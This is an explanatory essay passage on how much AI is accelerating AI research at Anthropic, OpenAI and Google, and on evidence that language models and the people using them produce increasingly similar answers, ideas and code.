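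In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives a similar ratio, estimating that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. When he wrote, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving this speedup. If he came to believe they were, his median forecast for a fully automated coder would shorten from four years away to about 1.3.

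Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement adds little support for either figure, since METR considers the polls very weak evidence and her own calculation could easily have given 4 or 20.

If METR is right about the acceleration, however, compute for experiments cannot be as severe a bottleneck as some economists fear. In the harshest case in the earlier substitution table, extra labour could at most double research effort, so labour alone could hardly make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Either AI labour can replace much of the missing compute, or Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments.

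Cotra's most striking conclusion, superintelligence within a year, requires the acceleration to compound. Suppose a company now makes a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, in six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the company's pace, an endless series of them fits into twelve months, as with the halving rounds described earlier. If each raises the pace by only 20 percent, the company gets through slightly more than two in the same time. METR's estimate of the present pace doesn't show which case applies, and Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive. The extrapolation requires a feedback loop above the threshold for self-sustaining growth, which earlier estimates mostly placed out of reach for now.

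### How models do on real research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which reported its models' monthly success rates from January to July on the tasks its own researchers gave them. In November it published an update with a longer series, more detail and a revised method. Google DeepMind released similar data with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period.

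Naam uses these figures to estimate that the time horizon for real work, at an 80 percent success rate, is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because Naam allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the models used.

Horizons estimated from models' ECI benchmark scores, at the same success rate, are far longer, at about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

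The gap exists partly because the two measures time different people. METR times generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist who already knows the code might do the same job up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, but the correction suggests that the benchmark may be wrong about real tasks by much less than 33-fold. The rest of the gap could arise because real work is messier and comes without a complete specification or an automatic test.

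An 80 percent horizon also excludes longer tasks that the models complete less reliably. METR's 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 was 10.7 times its 80 percent horizon. If the same factor applied at OpenAI, its models would succeed half the time on tasks of nearly three hours. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human help, so a system can meet it and still have a short horizon by Naam's measure.

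### Do researchers delegate harder tasks to better models?

Naam's stronger claim is about growth. In September he read OpenAI's series as flat. In the November data, he finds that the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If stricter timing alone explained the gap, it should have stayed about the same size, but it widened.

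But researchers do not choose these tasks at random, and their choices may change as models improve. Suppose they delegate two kinds of task, each taking a person half an hour.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on difficult tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are difficult | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success | 84% | 77.5% |

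The newer model is better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is lower because people trust it with more of the difficult ones. Sorting tasks by length would not reveal this, since every task in the example is equally long. Naam's adjustment removes ambiguous and impossible tasks but keeps tasks that are clear, possible and harder than what people delegated in the spring.

Selection can also make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers may not delegate work they expect it to fail at, so its success rate on delegated tasks could be higher than it would be on all their work. This affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, unless researchers become better at predicting failures.

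A fair test would give an older and a newer model the same sample of real tasks. Without such a test, slow growth in OpenAI's series is weak evidence that its models improved slowly. It is better evidence that researchers still have to check, and often correct, the results of whatever tasks they now delegate.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between automating tasks in AI research and speeding up AI progress. To see why the two can differ, suppose a project takes four weeks of programming, three weeks of waiting for experiments and three weeks of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

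Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Zvi reports that Todd, extrapolating from the company's data, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

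The share of work that Claude leads was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, and these two published values allow quite different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later, while an S-curve reaches 50 percent in October 2026 and 90 percent by February 2027. Neither forecast gives the speed of progress. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index also does not capture AI assistance with work that people lead, which METR's interviews suggest has provided most of the benefit so far.

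The parts of research that people still lead may also be the hardest to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. This is a very small sample, and an agent that produced acceptable research three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about 6 percent of the time. But the combination of competent engineering and unconvincing research fits METR's finding that models do worse when success depends on judgement.

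Software development outside the AI companies offers a larger sample. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but their releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Much of the additional code therefore never became a product, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

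These figures allow a rough check on Kwa's argument. In the kind of formula Cotra uses, 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases if coding has a weight of about 0.25. With that weight, the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would raise output about 1.7-fold, somewhat less than Kwa's minimum of 2. This is only an indication, because AI researchers are not ordinary software developers and the 2.8-fold increase in coding is the upper end of what the study found. The 1.7-fold result is close to the 1.6-fold contribution from AI that follows from METR's central estimates, but the two calculations measure different things and could agree by chance.

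### Can both findings be true?

The time an unreliable model saves depends on how long people spend checking and repairing its work. In the table, a researcher has a task that would take an hour without AI. Writing instructions takes five minutes, and the model succeeds half the time.

| Checking the result | If the model fails | Average time | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The researcher repairs it in 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 times as fast |
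| 5 minutes | The researcher starts again | 40 minutes | 1.5 times as fast |
| 30 minutes | The researcher starts again | 65 minutes | Slightly slower |

The success rate is the same in every row. A horizon of 16 minutes therefore shows that models cannot yet do long research tasks reliably on their own, but it doesn't show how much they speed up the people who use them. People at Anthropic told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. All of OpenAI's and Google's data is consistent with that.

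METR's estimate concerns how quickly models improve on well-specified problems, and much of the work behind that improvement is also fairly easy to check. For example, an engineer who makes training run faster can measure the result the same day. Anthropic's models could therefore improve on well-specified problems twice as fast as before while remaining unreliable at the vaguer tasks that make up the rest of a researcher's work.

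On this reading, AI is already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, probably by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7. That is a large effect for a technology that contributed little a year or two earlier, but it is much smaller than the 12-fold gain that the staff report. The speedup also depends on people to choose the problems and reject the bad answers.

The disagreement over growth is harder to resolve. If AI assistance is improving fast enough for the acceleration to compound, the share of real tasks that models complete without help should eventually rise quickly, even if people give them harder tasks. Naam reads OpenAI's records through October as showing no such rise. But nobody has published measurements of both acceleration and task completion for the same company. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, which Naam criticises for not releasing task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

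## Why language models give similar answers

The homogenisation argument depends on AI tools reproducing what is typical of their training material. If they do, models should give similar answers even to questions that have many good ones. A single model may give much the same answer each time someone asks, which makes further attempts less useful, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Different models may also give similar answers, in which case asking another model would add little.

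Researchers mostly measure sameness in three ways:

- Embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common.
- Clusters of ideas. A person or a model labels the main idea of each answer. Since a plain count treats an idea that appears once like one that appears a thousand times, researchers also calculate an effective number of ideas from the shares. Two equally common ideas give 2, and three ideas with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent give about 1.9.
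- Shared words. Software looks for identical phrases or, if each answer is a single word, for exact matches.

Exact matching misses answers that express the same idea in different words. Embedding similarity can give two answers a high score just because they share a topic and style, even when their ideas differ.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-examination

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to 25 models and took 50 answers per question from each. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and some shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek,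 without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart of the embeddings, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The researchers also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about eight models on average. All 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own way of answering.

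*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with a newer set of 15 models and added 11 topics, such as love, silence and food. The basic measurement, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request, was 0.805, in line with the original result.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what a similarity score of 0.8 means. The original study's baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which is easy to beat because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, a language and usually a format. They instead used the study's data to compare answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the ideas were identified, and 20 to 32 percent of the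 pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 percent of same-question pairs passed 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times as high, but the effect is much smaller than the original baseline suggests. The evidence for agreement between models is weakened most, because the low end of its reported range, 0.71 to 0.82, is close to the median for answers that express different ideas.

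The finding of two clusters did not hold up either. On the same kind of chart, all 12 topics showed more than two groups. The chart's two dimensions capture only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings, but three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings also found more than two clusters in every topic. The number varied widely by method, with one finding 22 to 41 clusters and another 4 to 23. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics.

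A language model then labelled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a pickpocket in 16.4 percent. The weaver came only fourth, at 13.6 percent. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

The models look little more original after this correction. Among the new answers that used a single metaphor, 85 percent chose the river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. The rarer images still matter for remedies because they show that models can produce other answers without retraining.

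Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### One word from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one thing in each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and repeated each request eight times. Because each answer is a single word, software can check whether two answers match without using embeddings.

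Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58 percent. When asked only to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common. For condiments, 91 percent of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

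Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using an older study in which American students listed as many examples as they could. He used only the first example each student gave. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For example, only 31 percent of the students began their list of trees with oak.

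The comparison is imperfect because the students were making lists, and pooling eight answers per model mixes each model's repetition of itself with disagreement between models. Parikh also gave each model a single vote in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer got 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is the clearest evidence that different models agree more than different people do, but it only covers naming things. A model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree might still write varied essays about trees.

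The census results are mixed on whether models' answers become more alike as the models improve. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older models in the same family, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. After Parikh separated small models from large ones, he found no clear trend across the main developers.

### Shared text and cautious sampling

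The most obvious reason language models give similar answers is that developers train them on much the same text. Companies draw on the same public web, which increasingly contains text written by earlier models. Jiang and colleagues mention both the shared data and the model-written text as possible explanations, but they could not test either because companies keep their training data secret.

If shared text causes the similar answers, it does so through more than word counts. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named were "potato". Picking among the models' answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would give the favourite an average share of 12 percent, while the models gave it 63 percent. The cause may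 be how often a word appears as an *example* of its category, which a general word count does not measure.

The next possible cause is sampling, the step in which software picks each token from the probabilities the model has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this step favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Another common method, top-p sampling, discards the least likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With top-p set to 0.9, the software keeps the first two, which together reach 90 percent, rescales their probabilities to about 67 and 33 percent, and never picks the third.

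Cautious sampling makes a model repeat itself, but it cannot explain most of the similarity in these studies. Parikh and Jiang's team both requested a temperature of 1 and still got highly concentrated answers, so the models' probabilities must already favour a few answers.

Longer reasoning seems to add to the effect. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning he could switch off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

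### How preference training sharpens a model's favourites

After pre-training, companies usually train models on human preferences. Raters judge answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training makes answers less varied because raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour the more familiar of two equally good answers.

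Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, assigned to its text. Raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. This doesn't prove that they were biased, because a typical answer may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct one, but the effect on the model would be the same either way.

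A short calculation shows how a slight preference can become a strong one. Let p be the probability that the model gives an answer before preference training, and suppose that

reward = quality + α × ln p

where α (alpha) is the strength of the typicality bias. Developers also penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities, and β (beta) is the strength of that penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p × e^(reward/β). Putting in the reward gives

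new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out, so training raises every probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The power is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias. With a power of 3, for example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and rescaling these gives the third row of the table.

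| Power | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 94% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 in two fits to the HelpSteer data. If α is 0.57 and two answers are equally good but one is twice as probable, the usual model of such comparisons implies that raters choose the more probable answer about 60 percent of the time. If β is half of α, training makes that answer eight times as probable as the other. Both estimates use an average probability per token, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for the size of the power.

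The last column of the table applies to two answers from one model, or one answer from each of two models that started with the same probabilities. If the starting favourites differ, sharpening makes the models agree less often. For example, if a second model starts with 30 percent for A, 60 for B and 10 for C, the chance that the two models agree falls from 37 percent before training to 20 percent after training with a power of 3, although each model repeats itself more. Preference training can therefore explain why a model repeats itself, but agreement between models also requires similar favourites before training.

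Reward models may add a bias of their own. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of many answers and found that reward models matched those judgements less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model still ranks one such answer above another, it will train the language model to favour that answer for no good reason. Some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, however, since any imperfect judge agrees less with others when the true differences are small.

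### Do the favourites come from the base model?

Recent studies of open models suggest that much of the similarity appears before preference training. Between pre-training and preference training, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate example answers to instructions. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured four models after each stage and found that their answers were already very similar after fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning added only a little similarity. Most of the similarity scores were above 0.7, but different ideas also scored roughly 0.7 in the re-examination, so these figures alone are weak evidence.

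Parikh's exact matching gives a similar result for OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23 percent in the base model to 54 percent after fine-tuning, then to 58 percent after preference training. Part of the first rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent expected by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise OLMo's figure of 68 percent, but it did put more probability on the most common answer.

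Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model on a small set of instructions that included 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model learned the format, and for four of the five topics it clearly favoured one image, which could not have come from the new examples. They then added one metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers.

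They conclude from this that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify favourites but not introduce them. This is too strong, because in their own results the model learned an implausible image after seeing it five to seven times. The word "serendipity" is another exception. OLMo's base model never gave it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 percent.

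Base models, which have had no further training, also strongly favoured certain metaphors. Fortier and colleagues began the text with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, and had three base models complete a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 chose a river 87 percent of the time, while OLMo 3 chose a thief 85 percent of the time and Qwen3 did so 76 percent of the time. All three preferred a shadow when the metaphor was about doubt. The metaphors varied more when the text had a plainer opening.

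These experiments cover metaphors on five topics, and Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pre-training text. Their findings are compatible with the typicality formula, which starts from the base model's probabilities and sharpens them. Most of a model's favoured answers seem to come from the base model, and later training largely determines how strongly it favours them. That later training can have a large effect. DeepSeek built version 3.2 from an earlier version 3 model without a new pre-training run, yet by Parikh's measure its answers were on average only a third as probable among the other models' answers as the earlier model's were. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also narrow the range of methods a model uses, as described earlier.

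### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety and improved human ratings by 25.7 percent. They found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, though quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

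Asking for probabilities may not be what makes the answers more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as or worse than asking for all the answers at once. With 100 answers to simple questions, also asking for probabilities raised one small Llama model's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4 to 93.8 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8 to 87.2 percent.

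Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that their labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, so some of the new variety might be vagueness. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

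Asking for originality can also move many models to the same few new answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44 percent of all responses were durian and 34 percent were rambutan.

Preference training with a power of 3 has the same effect on the table's three answers as lowering the temperature to a third, so raising the temperature to 3 would exactly restore the original 60, 30 and 10 percent. But raising it would also make misspellings and nonsense more likely, because the software applies temperature to every token. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites evidence that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty. Many users could not raise the temperature anyway. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before,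 which suggests that the services running them ignored the setting.

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. Most answers remained similar, which they took as a reason to look for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human evaluations had never shown min-p to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that companies can reword prompts internally, without any effort from users.

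*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) look for a remedy in training. A crude remedy would be to raise β, but the typicality formula shows that this would also weaken the reward for real quality. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.285, the power is 3. Doubling β lowers the power to 2 and lets answer C appear about five times as often, but being one point better than a rival then multiplies an answer's odds by only about 6, down from about 33. Removing the typicality bias from the reward would avoid this problem, if developers could separate the bias from the good reasons people have for preferring familiar text.

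The right amount of variety depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that variety is valuable in brainstorming but is an error when someone asks for the capital of France. A person asking how to manage severe pain needs a range of possible treatments, but the same safe dose every time.

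## Does using AI make people's work more alike?

Even if language models give similar answers, the people who use them may not produce similar work. They ask different questions, reject some suggestions and rewrite others. The third premise of the homogenisation argument is about what people produce, so the argument depends on how much similarity remains in the finished work.

### How better work can be less varied

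Suppose 100 people each have a different idea for a story. Readers would rate the ideas from 1 to 10, with ten ideas at each rating. A model then suggests the same new idea to everyone, and readers would rate it 7. The 60 people whose own ideas rate 6 or lower take it, and the others keep theirs. The average rating rises from 5.5 to 7.6, and nobody does worse. But the number of different ideas falls from 100 to 41.

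In this example, people give up only ideas that are worse than the suggestion, so the best ideas are kept. Some of the best would be lost if people took the suggestion just to save time, or if nobody could tell in advance which ideas were good, as is often the case in research. But if the 60 people each developed the suggestion in a different direction, much of the variety would return.

### The first experiments

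The claim that using language models makes people's work more alike comes largely from three experiments published in 2023 and 2024. Researchers had already found that single-word suggestions on smartphone keyboards make writing more predictable.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When using a model, writers could request five possible continuations at any point, and they accepted one about 70 percent of the time. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays produced with it.

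Padmakumar and He then had software summarise each essay's main points and measured how much the wording of these summaries overlapped within a topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT result was significantly higher than writing alone, by about 8 percent. The passages that people wrote themselves did not become more alike, so the increase came from InstructGPT's text. The difference between the two models fits the evidence that training after pre-training makes a model's most likely answers even more likely.

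Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with one optional story idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to up to five AI ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by writers working alone, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop them into a book. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. In the imaginary example above, too, a shared suggestion helps most where people's own ideas are weakest.

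The stories also became more alike. On a 0-to-100 scale of similarity, measured with embeddings, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the others by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

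*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compares ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". It analyses sessions with 33 people, who had eight minutes for each task, such as thinking of ways to improve a stuffed toy or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas, in more detail and across more categories, but felt less responsible for them.

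Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards, but each person's own ideas were equally varied with either tool. A ChatGPT user would therefore see the loss of variety only by comparing their list with other users' lists.

All three experiments randomized the tools or their order, so they can show that the models caused the similarity. But the tasks were short, the participants had little at stake, and the models are now several generations old.

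### What larger and newer studies found

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review of later experiments, combined 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety, which publication bias did not explain. The loss was greater when people had to come up with ideas within a narrow subject than when the task was mostly open-ended.

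The similarity may also last beyond the task. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes an analysis of studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had used AI. The loss of variety carried over to these tasks, although the researchers call the evidence preliminary. This result fits poorly with Padmakumar and He's finding that the writers' own passages were unaffected.

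In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays three times, each time with a different instruction. GPT-5 then scored every essay on several features. Average quality rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.7 on a six-point scale. The table shows how much the variance of the other scores (a measure of how far they spread around their average) changed from the original essays.

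| Feature | "Improve" the essay | Strengthen its argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite it freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion between and within paragraphs | –78% | –68% | –69% |
| Originality of structure | –36% | –29% | –52% |
| Depth of argument | –47% | +89% | –52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

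Cohesion scores show most clearly how improving essays can make them more alike. When the AI was told simply to improve the essay, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The weaker essays caught up, so the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. More specific instructions increased variety in depth of argument, which the simple instruction had reduced.

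These scores measure how much of a feature an essay has, so they can miss similarity in content. If GPT-5-mini added the same counterargument to half of the essays, the scores for viewpoints would spread further apart even though the essays had become more alike. The students also didn't choose the instructions or revise the results, so the study shows what happens when people hand in whatever the model returns.

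### Similar code, different methods

A large study of software offers better evidence about finished work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs that 28,926 people posted for 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, so they span ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

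Burtch wanted to distinguish similar wording from similar ideas, which earlier studies of people's work had rarely done. Sourati and colleagues (2026), whom Burtch cites, found that writing style in social media, news and scientific text had become less varied since ChatGPT appeared, but that does not show that people's ideas had converged too.

He began with the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices so that other people can repeat the result. Programmers usually consider the choice of seed unimportant, and they had long liked to use 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42 percent of the programs that set a seed used this number when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9 percent did in May 2026.

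Burtch then measured similarity between programs written for the same contest in two ways:

- For syntax, he counted the words and symbols in each program and the pairs they formed, giving more weight to those that few programs used.
- For meaning, he used an embedding model trained to find code that does similar jobs.

To check that the measures captured different things, Burtch built test programs that combined five modelling methods with five styles of naming variables. The syntax measure grouped the programs by naming style, while the embedding model grouped them by modelling method. In the main analysis, he masked the seeds, removed comments and left out copies of other people's programs.

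Before ChatGPT, the average distance in syntax between programs in a contest was steady at about 0.78. Afterwards it fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, which adds up to roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. The distance in meaning did not change significantly. The pattern was the same among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI cannot explain it.

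Contestants' code became more alike mostly in its variable names and its routines for loading data and drawing charts, but not in the choice of machine-learning algorithms.

The result for meaning is less certain than the one for syntax. The confidence interval for the monthly change in distance in meaning runs from –0.0021 to +0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as syntax did. Burtch's other measure is more reassuring. The number of independent ways in which programs in a contest differ fell clearly for syntax, but the data rule out a decline nearly as large for meaning.

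Contests with more AI-written comments had more similar approaches, although the association was about half as large as for syntax. The study supports Burtch's claim that syntax converged more than approach, but it does not show that approaches stayed as varied as before. It also cannot establish that AI caused the convergence, since other things changed after November 2022 and contestants choose which programs to publish.

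### What people leave to the model

Burtch explains the pattern by what people specify in their instructions. A contestant may tell the model which algorithm to use but not mention the random seed or the variable names. People's own choices stay varied, while the ones they leave to the model converge on its defaults. Burtch cites a 2026 randomised trial by Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues that supports this explanation. In the trial, ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

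By this explanation, ideas would also converge when people leave the approach to the model, as they do when they ask it for the best way to solve a problem. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tested what models suggest in that situation. They asked each model for the best or most promising response to climate change in 64 wordings, collected 50 answers to each wording, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics. They compared eight families of open models before and after post-training.

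The later training made the models' proposals less varied, and those of larger models were less varied still. For large models with this training, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base models, enough to raise a topic from 5 percent of answers to about 70 percent. Social and political change and alternative economic systems came up less often. On poverty and homelessness, the trained models favoured universal basic income and retraining over reforming landlordship.

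This is compatible with the Kaggle result because Peter and colleagues measured what models propose when people let them choose, while Burtch measured what contestants submitted after making many choices themselves. Contestants also had a strong reason to look for approaches others had missed. Someone drafting a speech on climate policy may have no such reason and take the first plausible answer. But Peter and colleagues did not study users, so their results show only that people who leave the choice to a model would see a narrower range of solutions. They also note that narrowing can be desirable, for example when it removes false or abusive answers.

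### Do scientists who use AI cover less ground?

A loss of variety matters most for progress in science, where people usually learn which ideas were good only after someone has pursued them. The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They found 310,957, or 0.75 percent.

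Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. When Hao and colleagues placed papers in an embedding space by subject, the area covered by samples of AI papers was 4.63 percent narrower than the area covered by samples of other papers. Papers that followed up on AI research also engaged with one another 22 percent less.

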